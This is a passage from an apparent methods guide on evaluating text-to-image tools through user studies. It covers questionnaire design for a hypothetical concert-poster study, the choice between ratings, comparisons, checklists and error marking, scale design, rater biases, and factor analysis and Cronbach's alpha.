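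With first-person ratings, only one person knows what they wanted from a given poster, so the team can't give each question to a different person. The next best option is to put each construct on a separate page and prevent participants from returning to earlier answers. Overall satisfaction should probably come first, because a page about missing details may lower the satisfaction people report. The other three pages can come in random order, which lets the team check whether the order changed the answers. Participants should see their written brief again only after all four pages. Otherwise they may judge the poster only against the five written requirements and forget the wishes they never wrote down.

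### Beauty and artistic vision in Promptify

An early study shows the value of asking separately about an image's appeal and its match to what the user wanted. *Promptify* (Brade, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool in which a language model expands a short idea into a detailed prompt for Stable Diffusion. Fourteen people with little experience of image generators used both this tool and a popular existing interface, starting from a favourite animal and a favourite artist or style. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated whether the images were aesthetically pleasing and whether the images matched their artistic vision. They gave both ratings for the first prompt and again after refining it. Other questions covered usefulness, ease of use, mental demand, effort and frustration.

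On the first prompt, people found the new tool's images significantly more pleasing, but the images did not match their artistic vision significantly better. The prompts may explain why. They averaged 34 words with the new tool and fewer than 9 with the old one, not counting common words like "the". Many of the extra words were style phrases that the tool suggested and the user had never thought of. Brade and colleagues suspect that the image model also skipped details as prompts got longer. For example, one prompt described a coyote watching a rabbit, but the image had no rabbit.

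If the questionnaire had only asked people how good the images were, the tool would have looked like a clear success. The study had only fourteen participants, and the average rating for artistic vision was still higher with the new tool, so the study doesn't rule out an improvement on that measure. The models are also long out of date. But a tool that adds attractive details to a request can still raise perceptual quality without bringing the image closer to what the user wanted.

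### A questionnaire about three gaps

Wen and colleagues had no standard measure to use, so they wrote a pair of statements for each of the three gaps that Subramonyam and colleagues describe, and a fourth pair on how well the system supported envisioning overall. Each pair has one positive and one negative statement, which people rated from 1 to 7. The table gives the shortened statements and the average score for each pair after reversing the negative one.

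| Dimension | Positive statement | Negative statement | Questioning tool | Text box | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | The system helped me work out how to get the best image of what I wanted | The system led me astray, and the image missed my aim | 5.48 | 4.45 | 0.36 |
| Instruction gap | The system helped me give it the right input | The way the system read my input disappointed me | 5.85 | 5.09 | 0.50 |
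| Intentionality gap | The system helped me clarify what I wanted | I was unsure how, or whether, the system could get closer to my intention | 4.91 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Overall | The system made me think of more images that would fit my goal | The system made it harder to imagine better alternatives | 5.59 | 4.81 | 0.30 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The effect size r is based on every possible pair of one questioning tool user and one text box user. It is the share of pairs in which the questioning tool's user gave the higher score, minus the share in which the text box's user did. An r of 0.50 means the questioning tool's user gave the higher score in about 75% of pairs, counting ties as half, and an r of 0.30 means about 65%. The instruction gap has the largest r but the smallest difference in points, because people using the same tool gave more similar scores on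 that dimension.

The 19.8% improvement compares the sums of the four averages, 21.84 and 18.23. That percentage depends on numbering the answers from 1 to 7. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 6, the improvement would be 25%. The difference of 3.61 points, on a total that can run from 4 to 28, is harder to misread.

A bigger problem is that only half of one statement plainly judges the image, though Wen and colleagues present the total as the perceived alignment between the images and people's intentions. That statement combines a complaint that the image missed the person's aim with a complaint that the system led them astray. Someone whose image fell short for another reason, perhaps because the model can't draw hands, can't agree with the first complaint without also agreeing with the second. The statement about how the system interpreted the input reflects the output indirectly.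 The other positive statements are about how much the tool helped the user work something out, provide input, clarify a wish or think of more options. The two intentionality statements aren't opposites either, because a tool could help someone realise exactly what they want but leave them unsure whether it could draw it.

Suppose a participant using the text box knows exactly what they want and gets it on the first try. The system did not help them clarify anything or suggest a wider range of images, so if they answer honestly, they will rate those statements low. Their total could be mediocre even though the poster is exactly what they wanted. A participant who enjoyed the questions and discovered a taste for large lettering could score higher with a worse poster.

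So the questionnaire mostly measures how well a tool helps people form and express an intention. That is worth measuring, and tools that ask questions exist largely for this purpose. Several users of the questioning tool said the final picture closely matched the one in their head, which suggests that the images improved too, but the scores don't measure how much closer the images came to what users wanted. An item such as "The final image is what I want" would have addressed this directly. Zheng and colleagues also wrote their own alignment items, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

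### Usability and workload scales

More standard questionnaires exist for system performance. The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements about a system, such as that it is easy to use or needlessly complex. Half are positive and half negative, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. To get the score, researchers subtract 1 from each positive answer, subtract each negative answer from 5, add up the results and multiply by 2.5. The score runs from 0 to 100 but isn't a percentage. In Xu and colleagues' study, *DuetUI* scored 73.65 and Stitch, a Google tool that generates interface designs, scored 63.5.

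The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988, has people rate the work instead of the system. It has six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Performance means how successful the person feels they were, so it overlaps with satisfaction and perceived intent alignment. Researchers often average all six ratings, but those who want to keep the constructs apart should report performance separately. Brade and colleagues used only mental demand, effort and frustration, which avoids the overlap.

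Wen and colleagues found no significant difference in workload on any of the six ratings. This is reassuring, since answering questions might have been tiresome, but their summary that alignment rose "without increased workload" claims more than this result shows. They chose the sample size to detect a moderate difference, so the study could easily have missed a small one.

Usability scores for a generative tool are hard to interpret. Park, Dillmann and colleagues argue that scales like the SUS assume a system that responds in much the same way each time, so a low score points to the interface. With a generative tool, a low score may also reflect slow responses, false statements or irrelevant pictures. For example, a person might agree with the SUS statement "I thought there was too much inconsistency in this system" because the menus are muddled, or because the same prompt produced a trumpeter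 the first time and a saxophonist the second. In one of the in-car studies, follow-up interviews showed that false answers, delays and unexpected output often influenced the SUS ratings. In another study, designers gave low scores on a similar scale, the User Experience Questionnaire, to a feature that turned scribbles into images, and sometimes blamed the incoherent pictures.

High scores are ambiguous for the same reason, because a better model can make a clumsy interface seem pleasant. In Xu and colleagues' study, the SUS can't show how much of the ten-point lead came from what the tools produced and how much from how people operated them. One participant said *DuetUI* "basically gives me the plan directly", while Stitch designs a program that the user would then need to use. Putting the same model behind both interfaces, as Park and colleagues did when comparing interface generators,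 removes most of the ambiguity from a comparison, though not from either score on its own.

Park, Dillmann and colleagues recommend keeping the standard scales, which make studies comparable, and adding questions about trust, confidence and intent, along with a short open question after each task. "What did you expect to happen?" is a good open question because participants often blame the wrong thing. In one of the image studies, people blamed unexpected pictures on their own "bad writing" when they weren't sure that the tool had recognised their input. The researchers based this advice on a look back at their own four studies and did not test whether the added questions separate interface problems from model problems. For the poster study, the simplest precaution is to run tools A and B on the same model and log what the model did.

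### What to log instead of asking

People are poor judges of how long a task takes. Xu and colleagues' participants rated *DuetUI* as more efficient than Stitch (3.83 against 3.40 out of 5), but their logged times did not differ significantly (188 seconds per task against 195). With *DuetUI*, they spent 20 seconds writing or choosing prompts, compared with 49 for Stitch, and gave 11.4 inputs per task, compared with 2.6. By "efficient" they may have meant that they typed less, or that the time felt better spent. The rating is useful as a record of how the work felt, but would be misleading as evidence of speed.

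The poster team should therefore log response times, failed generations, the number of attempts and the total time, and keep every prompt and picture. Park, Dillmann and colleagues recommend labelling events such as long delays and false output, so that researchers can compare sessions with and without them. In one study, they also logged which model made each image, because they had switched between two models to keep response times acceptable. Even a team that uses only one model should record its version, in case the provider updates it during the study.

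A log that counts only one kind of work can mislead. Wen and colleagues' participants needed about three fewer attempts with the questioning tool, but the 64 people who used it also answered 676 questions, between ten and eleven each. Counting only the images would overstate how much effort the tool saved. In the poster study, the log needs to include tool B's questions as well as the attempts.

Other parts of system performance exist only in the user's experience. Someone who makes twenty attempts may be struggling with the tool or enjoying it, and the log looks much the same in both cases. A ten-second wait may annoy one person and give another time to think. So the questionnaire should ask about effort, control and whether the wait was acceptable, and the software should record the number of attempts and the length of the wait.

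### A questionnaire for the concert posters

The following questionnaire has three items for each construct. Participants rate how much they agree with each statement. "(R)" marks the negative items, whose scores the team reverses, and would not appear on the participant's screen.

| Construct | What it judges | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | The whole session | Taking everything together, I am satisfied with this session.<br>This session was worth my time.<br>I am disappointed with how this session turned out. (R) |
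| Perceptual quality | This poster, whatever the participant wanted | This poster is attractive to look at.<br>This poster looks professionally made.<br>I can see visual defects in this poster, such as blurred or distorted shapes. (R) |
| System performance | The tool | The tool let me change what I wanted to change.<br>The tool responded quickly enough for me.<br>Using the tool took a lot of effort. (R) |
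| Perceived intent alignment | This poster, compared with what the participant wants now | This poster is what I want.<br>This poster has the mood I want.<br>Something I want is missing from this poster. (R) |

Each page needs a sentence of instructions. On the perceptual quality page, people should judge the poster as if a stranger had made it for someone else. On the intent alignment page, they should answer based on what they want now, even if they had something else in mind at the start. Asking about current wishes suits this study because the written brief already records the original ones, and outside raters will check the poster against it. A study without a brief might need a second set of items about the original idea.

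The system performance items deliberately cover different things, since a fast tool can be hard to control, so the team should report them separately as well as together. It could also give the perceptual quality page to outside raters, who would see the posters without seeing the briefs or knowing which tool made them.

The faulty *AI Chains* statement from earlier combines satisfaction with meeting a goal. It can be repaired by splitting it into two statements, adapted here to the posters: "Taking everything together, I am satisfied with this session" and "This poster is what I want". A participant can then report liking a poster that isn't quite what they want.

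Wen and colleagues' negative statement about the capability gap combines a complaint about the system with a complaint about the image. The part about the image becomes "Something I want is missing from this poster". The part about the system could become "The tool steered me away from what I wanted", a good item to add to the questionnaire above. Tool B's menus might lead people towards whatever the tool can draw, and this item lets them report that if they noticed it.

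Before giving the questionnaire to the 128 participants, the team should try it on a handful of people and ask them to explain each answer aloud. If someone gives "This poster looks professionally made" a low rating because they made it themselves and aren't a professional, the wording needs to change.

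## Choosing between rating scales, comparisons and checklists

In the poster questionnaire, participants rate how much they agree with statements about their own posters. Outside raters could do the same, or they could choose between two posters, answer yes-or-no questions, or mark whatever looks wrong. These formats differ in cost and in what they can reveal, and they sometimes rank the same models differently.

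### Four ways to judge a poster

Suppose a rater is checking a poster against a participant's five written requirements, and the poster meets them all except that one letter of the band's name is wrong.

For an overall rating, the rater answers one question, such as "How well does this poster match the brief?", on a scale from 1 to 5, and the team averages the answers of several raters. This is quick, and raters can consider things nobody thought to list. But an average of 3 doesn't show that the poster has a spelling mistake. Ratings on two different scales are also hard to compare. In *Q-Eval-100K*, Zhang, Kou and colleagues (2025) collected separate ratings of visual quality and of the match with the prompt for 100,000 generated images and videos. Quality got the lower scores, and they concluded that it lags behind the match with the prompt. That may be true, but the raters may also have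 just been stricter about quality.

For a comparison, the rater sees two posters made from the same brief and picks the one that fits it better. The simplest score is the share of comparisons a tool wins. To put many outputs on one scale, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output i a quality value qᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(qᵢ) / (exp(qᵢ) + exp(qⱼ))

A program then finds the values that best fit the raters' choices. An output whose value is 1 higher than another's should win about 73% of the time. Adding 10 to every value changes none of these predictions, so the values measure how much better one output is than another, but not whether either is good. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler score with the same limitation. A translation got two penalty points if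 the rater found it much worse than the other, one if it was worse, and none if the two were about the same. Two useless translations therefore score the same as two perfect ones. The work of comparing every pair also grows quickly as outputs are added, because n outputs make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 1,225 for 50 outputs.

For a checklist, someone turns the brief into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the band's name spelt correctly?", and the score is the share of "yes" answers. The misspelt poster gets 80%, and the team can see where it failed. Each added question takes time to write and to answer. A checklist misses any fault that no question covers, and all faults count equally unless the team weights them.

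To mark errors, the rater clicks on a misspelt word, for example, or paints over a distorted hand. The score might be the share of words that are right, the share of the picture left unmarked, or a count of errors weighted by seriousness. Marking gives the most detail and usually takes the longest. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), marking the words of a prompt that a picture failed to match took about 30 seconds longer per picture than giving an overall rating. For translations, Song and colleagues estimate that choosing the better of two costs about a third less than marking errors. Marking regions works badly when something the prompt asked for, such as a trumpeter, is missing from the picture, because there is nothing to paint over.

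### Do people compare better than they rate?

Two raters may disagree about what deserves a 4 but still agree on which of two pictures is better. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* using 150 Chinese paintings. Five experts for each of three kinds of painting rated five aspects, such as composition, from 1 to 5, and also compared the same paintings in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how well the rankings agreed, from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

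The experts made 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings, so random errors were more likely to cancel out in the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equal. Some of that advantage may still come from the coarse rating scale, since sorting 50 paintings into five grades produces many ties.

The comparisons ranked the paintings but did not show how good each one was in absolute terms. Zhao and colleagues therefore used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points for scoring the rest. With these fixed points, two ways of calculating scores from the comparisons differed by an average of 0.157 points on the 1-to-5 scale, compared with 0.282 without them. To save effort, the team used only half of the possible pairs. In a separate check, a ranking from half the pairs correlated at 0.986 with a ranking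 from all of them.

Song and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or just chose the better of two. The researchers converted all the results into judgments of which translation was better and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. For Chinese to English, alpha was 0.22 for separate marking, 0.25 for side-by-side marking and 0.24 for simple choice. For English to German, it was 0.23, 0.36 and 0.24. All of these are low, partly because the pairs came from systems of similar quality. Side-by-side marking did help translators treat shared errors consistently. When they saw the translations separately, they often marked a shared error in only one. By the researchers' measure, marks on shared errors matched 27% of the time for Chinese to English and 45% for English to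 German with separate marking, compared with 68% and 79% with side-by-side marking.

The format can also change which system scores best. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers and found that they conflicted in 58% of 500 cases judged by people. That figure exaggerates the problem, because two answers with equal ratings count as a tie and any preference between them counts as a conflict. They also tested two methods of picking a chatbot's best answer, one trained on comparisons and the other on ratings. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained method beat the original chatbot by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained method beat it by 5.3. When people rated answers, the leads were 4 points for the comparison-trained method and 5 for the rating-trained one. Bansal and colleagues suggest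 that people reward detail when they rate and accuracy when they compare.

### Points, labels, midpoints and "unsure"

A team that uses ratings still has to design the scale. A scale with too few points hides differences between good outputs. If most posters get the highest mark, the two tools will look equal. *Designing questionnaires* compares two response scales in a healthcare survey. On a scale with three labelled categories, 80% of answers to one question were in the best category. On a scale from 0 to 10, only 48% of answers to the same question were at the top.

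Adding points to a rating scale helps less as the scale gets longer. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, gave 3,434 school students a career-interest questionnaire in ten versions, with response scales ranging from five points to a continuous line. Reliability levelled off at about seven or eight points, although it was highest for the 101-point scale and the continuous line. The students were answering questions about themselves, so the result applies only loosely to someone judging a poster.

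The best number of points also depends on the wording. Some scales ask whether people agree with a statement, while others name the quality itself, as in "How attractive is this poster?", with answers from "not at all attractive" to "extremely attractive". DeCastellarnau (2017), in *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, reviews studies in which agree–disagree scales did not improve beyond five points, while scales that name the quality improved up to somewhere between seven and eleven. DeCastellarnau also finds that these scales give better data than agree–disagree scales. The poster questionnaire uses agreement throughout. Its reversed items offset people's tendency to agree, but the team could also reword the most important statement as "How close is this poster to what you want?"

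If only the ends of a scale have labels, raters have to decide for themselves what the points in between mean. Most of the studies DeCastellarnau reviews find that labelling every point makes answers more reliable, though it also makes people more inclined to agree and less inclined to use the extremes. It is hard to write seven labels that everyone reads in the same order, and Otani and colleagues piloted the wording of theirs. Five labels for how closely an output matches what a person wants could run from "not at all what I want" through "partly what I want" to "exactly what I want".

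A neutral midpoint only makes sense between two opposites, such as agreeing and disagreeing, and even there its meaning can be unclear. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a review of expert surveys, notes that people may choose the midpoint because they are neutral, have no opinion or don't want to be negative. Researchers can also misread it. *Male Choice Hypothesis* criticises a series of psychology studies for labelling only the ends of a five-point scale and then counting the middle answer as positive.

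An "unsure" option keeps people with no opinion from choosing the middle of the scale. Many survey researchers oppose it because it produces missing data, and DeCastellarnau finds the evidence mixed. The case for it is stronger when people judge generated outputs, because they may lack a stable opinion or the knowledge to form one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical content different preference scores. In 57% of them, the content offered no plausible basis for a stable preference, and in another 32%, several reasonable standards conflicted. For example, one person gave a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model both an 87 and a 54, and a researcher who saw only one of those scores would take it for a firm opinion.

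Raters who don't realise they are unsure won't press an "unsure" button. The button is more useful if it is split into "I don't know enough to judge" and "I can't decide". The team can supply missing knowledge, but more information may not help a rater decide whether a poster is shabby enough.

### How the rest of the test changes a score

People tend to use the whole scale whatever they are rating, which researchers call range-equalizing bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, began with an earlier test in which listeners rated 187 systems, mostly speech synthesizers, from 1 to 5. They ran new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 systems. In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any sample from the top 11. Listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s, even though five of the "systems" were recordings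 of natural speech. The mean rating of the worst of the 11 fell by 1.28 points.

Listeners still gave high marks more often than low ones, so they kept some of their original standards. The narrower test also separated good systems better, with significant differences between 25 of the 55 possible pairs, compared with 2 in the original test. Cooper and Yamagishi didn't repeat the full test with new listeners, so a change of listeners may account for some of the drop. But they cite a similar result from another team, which replayed three speech systems from 2013 alongside four modern ones. The old systems' scores fell by a full point, although their order stayed the same.

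This makes it risky to compare scores from different studies. Tacotron 2, a speech synthesizer, scored 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi note that these tests differed in many ways, but stronger competing systems may explain part of the drop. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to include rival systems in their own listening test instead of quoting scores from earlier papers. It also recommends reporting the exact question and the scale's range and increments.

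Another precaution is to include fixed examples of known quality. In a MUSHRA test, listeners hear several systems together with a high-quality reference and one or more deliberately poor "anchors". *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) presents a version that is easier to run at scale and could still separate high-quality systems when simple ratings bunched near the top. This version works best when the reference and anchors closely bracket the expected quality. Scores can still shift with the mix of good and bad samples even when the anchors stay the same, as happened in an experiment cited by Cooper and Yamagishi.

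The poster team could give every outside rater the same two extra posters, one competent and one flawed. Participants rating their own posters are harder to hold to a common standard, because each has seen different failed attempts. Someone who has just discarded nineteen bad posters may rate the twentieth generously. If tool A produces more failures than tool B, tool A's users may judge their final posters more leniently, which would hide some of tool B's advantage.

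### Gecko: four formats on the same pictures

Wiles and colleagues used all four formats to evaluate images from Imagen, Muse, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The models are now out of date, but few studies have compared formats so thoroughly. About 1,000 prompts came from existing collections, and another 1,000 were written to test specific skills, such as counting or rendering text. Forty raters gave about 108,000 answers over 2,675 hours, or roughly a minute and a half per answer.

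Raters scored how well a picture matched the prompt overall from 1 to 5, marked each word of the prompt as matching or not, answered automatically written questions, or chose which of two pictures matched better. Every format had an "unsure" option. The table shows the range of Krippendorff's alpha across the four models, or across the six pairs of models for comparisons.

| Format | Prompts from existing collections | Prompts testing specific skills |
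|---|---|---|
| Marking words | 0.66–0.82 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Checklist | 0.57–0.72 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Overall rating | 0.36–0.78 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Choice between two | 0.39–0.54 | 0.49–0.60 |

Comparisons generally had the lowest agreement, which seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from how agreement was calculated. When raters score single pictures, scoring a terrible picture below an excellent one counts towards their agreement, but raters comparing pairs only agree if they pick the same winner, even when the two pictures are about equally good. Zhao and colleagues combined each expert's comparisons into a ranking before measuring agreement, so disagreements over similar pictures had less effect.

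On the prompts from existing collections, the ranking of the models depended on the format. Overall ratings and word marking both put Stable Diffusion 1.5 significantly ahead of Imagen, while the checklist and the comparisons put Imagen significantly ahead. A team that used only one format would have reported a clear winner without knowing that another format would reverse the result. The formats agreed much more on the prompts that tested specific skills. Wiles and colleagues suggest that raters may find it easy to check a skill such as drawing the right colour, even when the skill is hard for a model.

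They also checked how well scores for single pictures predicted which picture raters would choose side by side. Even on prompts selected for high agreement, scores from each of the three other formats predicted the choice correctly only about 71% or 72% of the time. So two formats can identify the same model as better overall and still give conflicting results for many individual pictures.

On the skill prompts, the "unsure" rate was also higher for the checklist (30% to 33%) than for overall ratings (2% to 4%). One difficult prompt asks for a Nexus One, an old phone, on a bench. A rater who has never seen one can still give the picture an overall rating of 4, but can't honestly answer a checklist question about whether the phone is a Nexus One.

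### Fitting the format to the fault

In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues argue that no single format suits every kind of fault. Six annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning judged pictures in several ways. The study used 30 prompts and three image generators for each of three problems.

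| What people judged | Format | Alpha (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual artifacts, such as distorted shapes | Overall rating | 0.39 (0.27–0.50) |
| | Painting over the faulty regions | 0.82 (0.56–0.89) |
| Accuracy of lettering | One yes-or-no question | 0.63 (0.47–0.75) |
| | Overall rating | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) |
| | Marking each word | 0.89 (0.79–0.94) |
| Landmarks, artistic styles and named things | Yes-or-no question | 0.47 (0.25–0.68) |
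| | Yes-or-no question with reference pictures | 0.57 (0.47–0.66) |
| | Rating with reference pictures | 0.64 (0.54–0.72) |

For lettering, raters marked each expected word as right or wrong and also marked gaps that contained extra text. The score was

max(0, correct words − gaps with extra text) / expected words

If a poster should say "The Cellar Five, Thursday 12 March" but has one misspelt word and one stray word, marking it word by word gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 67%. A single yes-or-no question would give it the same mark as a poster covered in gibberish. Marking words is clearly more informative than a yes-or-no question, but its advantage over an overall rating is less certain because the two intervals overlap.

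The clearest effect of the reference pictures was to cut "unsure" answers from 63% to 2.5%. Most raters had evidently lacked knowledge that three pictures could supply. The intervals for agreement overlap here too, so we can't tell from these figures which version of the question is best. Reference pictures also change the task slightly, since raters may look for resemblance to those three instead of judging the style more broadly.

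Painting over artifacts produced the largest gain in agreement, but its score has a serious weakness. The score is based on the share of pixels that raters marked, and a mangled hand can ruin a poster while covering very few pixels. In a later test of four generators, the average scores ran from 0.995 to 0.998, where 1 is best. Eldesokey and colleagues suggest that recent models have largely closed the gap on artifacts, but the models could still differ a good deal in how serious their artifacts are. The small areas also cast doubt on another of their results, that raters differed by at least 40% of the scale on 62.2% of pictures with overall ratings but on none with painting. If raters marked areas as small as those in the later test, they could hardly have differed by that much. It would be better to keep the painted regions, which show where the faults are, and have raters say how serious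 each fault is.

### Why agreement isn't enough

When a question has a definite answer, very low agreement between raters is a good reason to distrust the format. High agreement is a weaker reason to trust it, because a team can raise agreement by asking about less. Suppose two raters agree 95% of the time on each of the first four poster requirements, but only 60% of the time on whether the mood is late-night and slightly shabby. Average agreement is 88%. If the team deletes the mood question, agreement rises to 95%, but a poster that looks like a bank advertisement can now pass the checklist.

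Checklists tend to omit things the user wanted but didn't mention in the prompt, because the reasons for leaving them out of the prompt are likely to keep them off the checklist too.

The Gecko prompts show a similar pattern. Among prompts from existing collections, those with the highest agreement averaged 54 characters, compared with 173 for those with the most disagreement. In the skill set, "five cats" was among the prompts with high agreement, and "a futuristic sculpture made of smooth metal" was among those with low agreement. Wiles and colleagues found that the formats agreed better on a subset of reliable prompts, but they acknowledge that using only this subset may exclude meaningful prompts. A benchmark restricted in this way would largely miss a model's strengths on the excluded prompts.

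Raters can also agree about the wrong question. In one Gecko example, the prompt asked for no cars, but the automatically written checklist question was whether there were cars. Three pictures got full marks from overall ratings and word marking but only 0.5 from the checklist. In *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) let annotators flag prompts that a language model had split badly into checklist items. They also collected an overall rating of every picture, and a team could look for gaps between the overall and checklist scores to find faulty questions. When overall ratings differed by two points or more, they collected more ratings and averaged them. Averaging more ratings reduces the effect of careless answers, but if a prompt has two reasonable meanings, it only gives a steadier average of two different judgements.

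Medical educators have faced the same choice when examining practical skills. According to *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, earlier studies suggested that experts' overall ratings reflect growing competence better than checklists do. In its own test of 45 physicians, both formats distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* notes that checklists often miss why a performance was poor, though overall ratings are more open to bias. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, by contrast, the checklist had poor reliability and no significant correlation with a knowledge test (0.14), while the overall rating had a weak but significant one (0.27). These correlations are too close to show which format is more valid, and a knowledge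 test is an imperfect measure of practical skill.

A better test of a format for measuring intent alignment is how well its scores predict the ratings of the people who wanted the posters. Suppose outside raters' checklist scores have an alpha of 0.9 but correlate only weakly with the participants' own ratings, while their overall ratings have an alpha of 0.6 and correlate strongly. The overall ratings would probably be capturing something the checklist leaves out. That could still be the posters' polish rather than their fit to what participants wanted, so the team would need to look at the posters on which the two formats disagree.

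Participants can also mark their own posters. Someone who never thought to write "no neon" can still circle a neon sign and say it's wrong. Participants don't have to list their wishes in advance, so marking can uncover wishes that the brief left out. They should also have a box for naming anything that is missing from the poster.

### Matching the format to the construct

For the poster study, the team could combine the formats as follows.

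| Construct | Who judges | Main format | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual quality | Outside raters who haven't seen the brief | Choice between two posters | Ratings of some posters, to show whether any are good, and marked regions for visual defects |
| System performance | The participant | Separate ratings of control, speed and effort | Logged times and attempts |
| Prompt adherence | Outside raters who see the prompt | Checklist, with word-by-word marking for lettering | An overall rating, to expose badly written questions |
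| Intent alignment: written requirements | Outside raters who see the brief | Checklist with an "unsure" option | Reference pictures for unfamiliar places or styles |
| Intent alignment: unspoken wishes | The participant | Rating of how close the poster is to what they want | Marking what is wrong, naming what is missing and choosing between this poster and alternatives |
| Overall satisfaction | The participant | Rating of the whole session | A short open question about the reason |

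## Testing whether the questions measure different things

The poster questionnaire has a separate page for each construct, but participants could still record the same general impression on every page. All four scores would then reflect a single judgement. The team therefore has to check that the items on each page measure the same construct, and that this construct is distinct from those on the other pages. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) recommends starting with experts and a few interviews. The statistical tests come later because they need a few hundred completed questionnaires.

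### Expert review and pilot interviews

A panel of experts judges whether each item fits the definition of its construct. Boateng and colleagues suggest five to seven judges. Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, suggest three to ten, including methodologists and people who know the subject. For the posters, that could mean a survey researcher and some graphic designers. Panels often rate how relevant each item is, but an item can be relevant to two constructs, so the team could also give the panel the four definitions and the twelve items in random order and ask them to match each item to a definition. If several experts put "This poster has the mood I want" under perceptual quality, the item needs rewording.

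For interviews in which people explain their answers aloud, Boateng and colleagues recommend five to fifteen people over two or three rounds. The later rounds let researchers test their corrections to the first draft.

For *Human-Centered Evaluation of RAG Outputs*, Mangold and Hoffmann (2025) turned an existing list of qualities into a questionnaire for judging systems that look up passages in documents and then write an answer based on them. Each quality had one item, answered on a rating scale. They piloted the draft on 38 answers and found two problems. Some qualities, such as "logical coherence" and "internal consistency", were too close in meaning to separate, and no item covered repetition. They revised the draft and had two raters judge four new answers on twelve qualities. One of the raters also saw ratings and explanations from a language model, GPT-4o.

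The human raters did not always follow the definitions. One marked answers down for mixing formatting styles, although the description of "stylistic coherence" didn't ask for consistency. "Topical correctness" covered only whether an answer addressed what the user wanted to know, but human ratings of it fell when the answer contained a factual error, while the language model's ratings did not. A rater also pointed out that "objectively true" could mean true according to the source document, common sense or a web search.

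Mangold and Hoffmann dropped the item on factual correctness, since another item already compared the answer with its source. They rewrote the formatting item so that raters judge consistency, and renamed topical correctness "user intent correctness". The new name is broader than what the item measures. The top rating still means only that the response fits "the thematic context of the query", so an answer on the right topic could score 5 even if the user wanted two sentences and got two pages. They didn't test the renamed item on new raters. They acknowledge that two raters are too few to validate a questionnaire, but even one person's misreading is a good reason to re-examine an item's definition.

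### Factor analysis

Once enough people have completed the questionnaire, the team can calculate how strongly each pair of items correlates. Factor analysis explains these correlations by a smaller number of unobserved variables, or factors. With one factor, the model for a person's answer to item i is

xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

F is the person's position on the factor, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the answer, including quirks of the item's wording. λᵢ is the item's loading, which measures how closely the item follows the factor. If all scores are standardised, a loading of 0.8 means the factor accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in answers to that item. Two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

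In an exploratory analysis, the researcher looks at which items load together and decides how many factors to keep. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor and checks how well that model reproduces the correlations between items. One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is best and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. Another is the root-mean-square error of approximation (RMSEA), where 0 is best and they usually want less than 0.08 or 0.06. The confirmatory analysis needs new data because a structure found in one sample may partly reflect chance patterns in that sample.

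For the posters, the team hopes to find three factors (perceptual quality, perceived intent alignment and overall satisfaction) with three items each. An item that loads on two factors probably needs rewording. If the intent and satisfaction items all load on one factor, participants probably aren't distinguishing intent alignment from satisfaction.

The system performance items don't belong in this analysis. Stefana and colleagues distinguish a scale, whose items all reflect one underlying thing, from an index, whose items are separate components of what is being measured. Control, speed and effort are components of system performance, so low correlations between them wouldn't be a problem.

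Boateng and colleagues recommend ten respondents per item, or 200 to 300 in total. With nine items, the 128 participants satisfy the first rule but not the second. It would be safer to test the questionnaire beforehand on a separate group of people who make posters with either tool.

Factor analysis only identifies items whose answers rise and fall together. The researcher names the factors and can name them badly, because items may correlate for reasons other than a shared construct, such as using similar vocabulary or being worded in the same direction.

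### Internal consistency

Cronbach's alpha summarises how strongly the items for one construct go together. The standardised version depends only on the number of items, k, and the mean correlation between them, r̄:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Suppose the three intent items have a mean correlation of 0.60 after the team has reversed the negative one. Then

α = (3 × 0.60) / (1 + 2 × 0.60) = 1.80 / 2.20 = 0.82

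Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70, so the team can reasonably average the three items. If alpha were 0.40, the team should first check that it had reversed the scores for the negative item, and then look for an item that participants read differently from the others.

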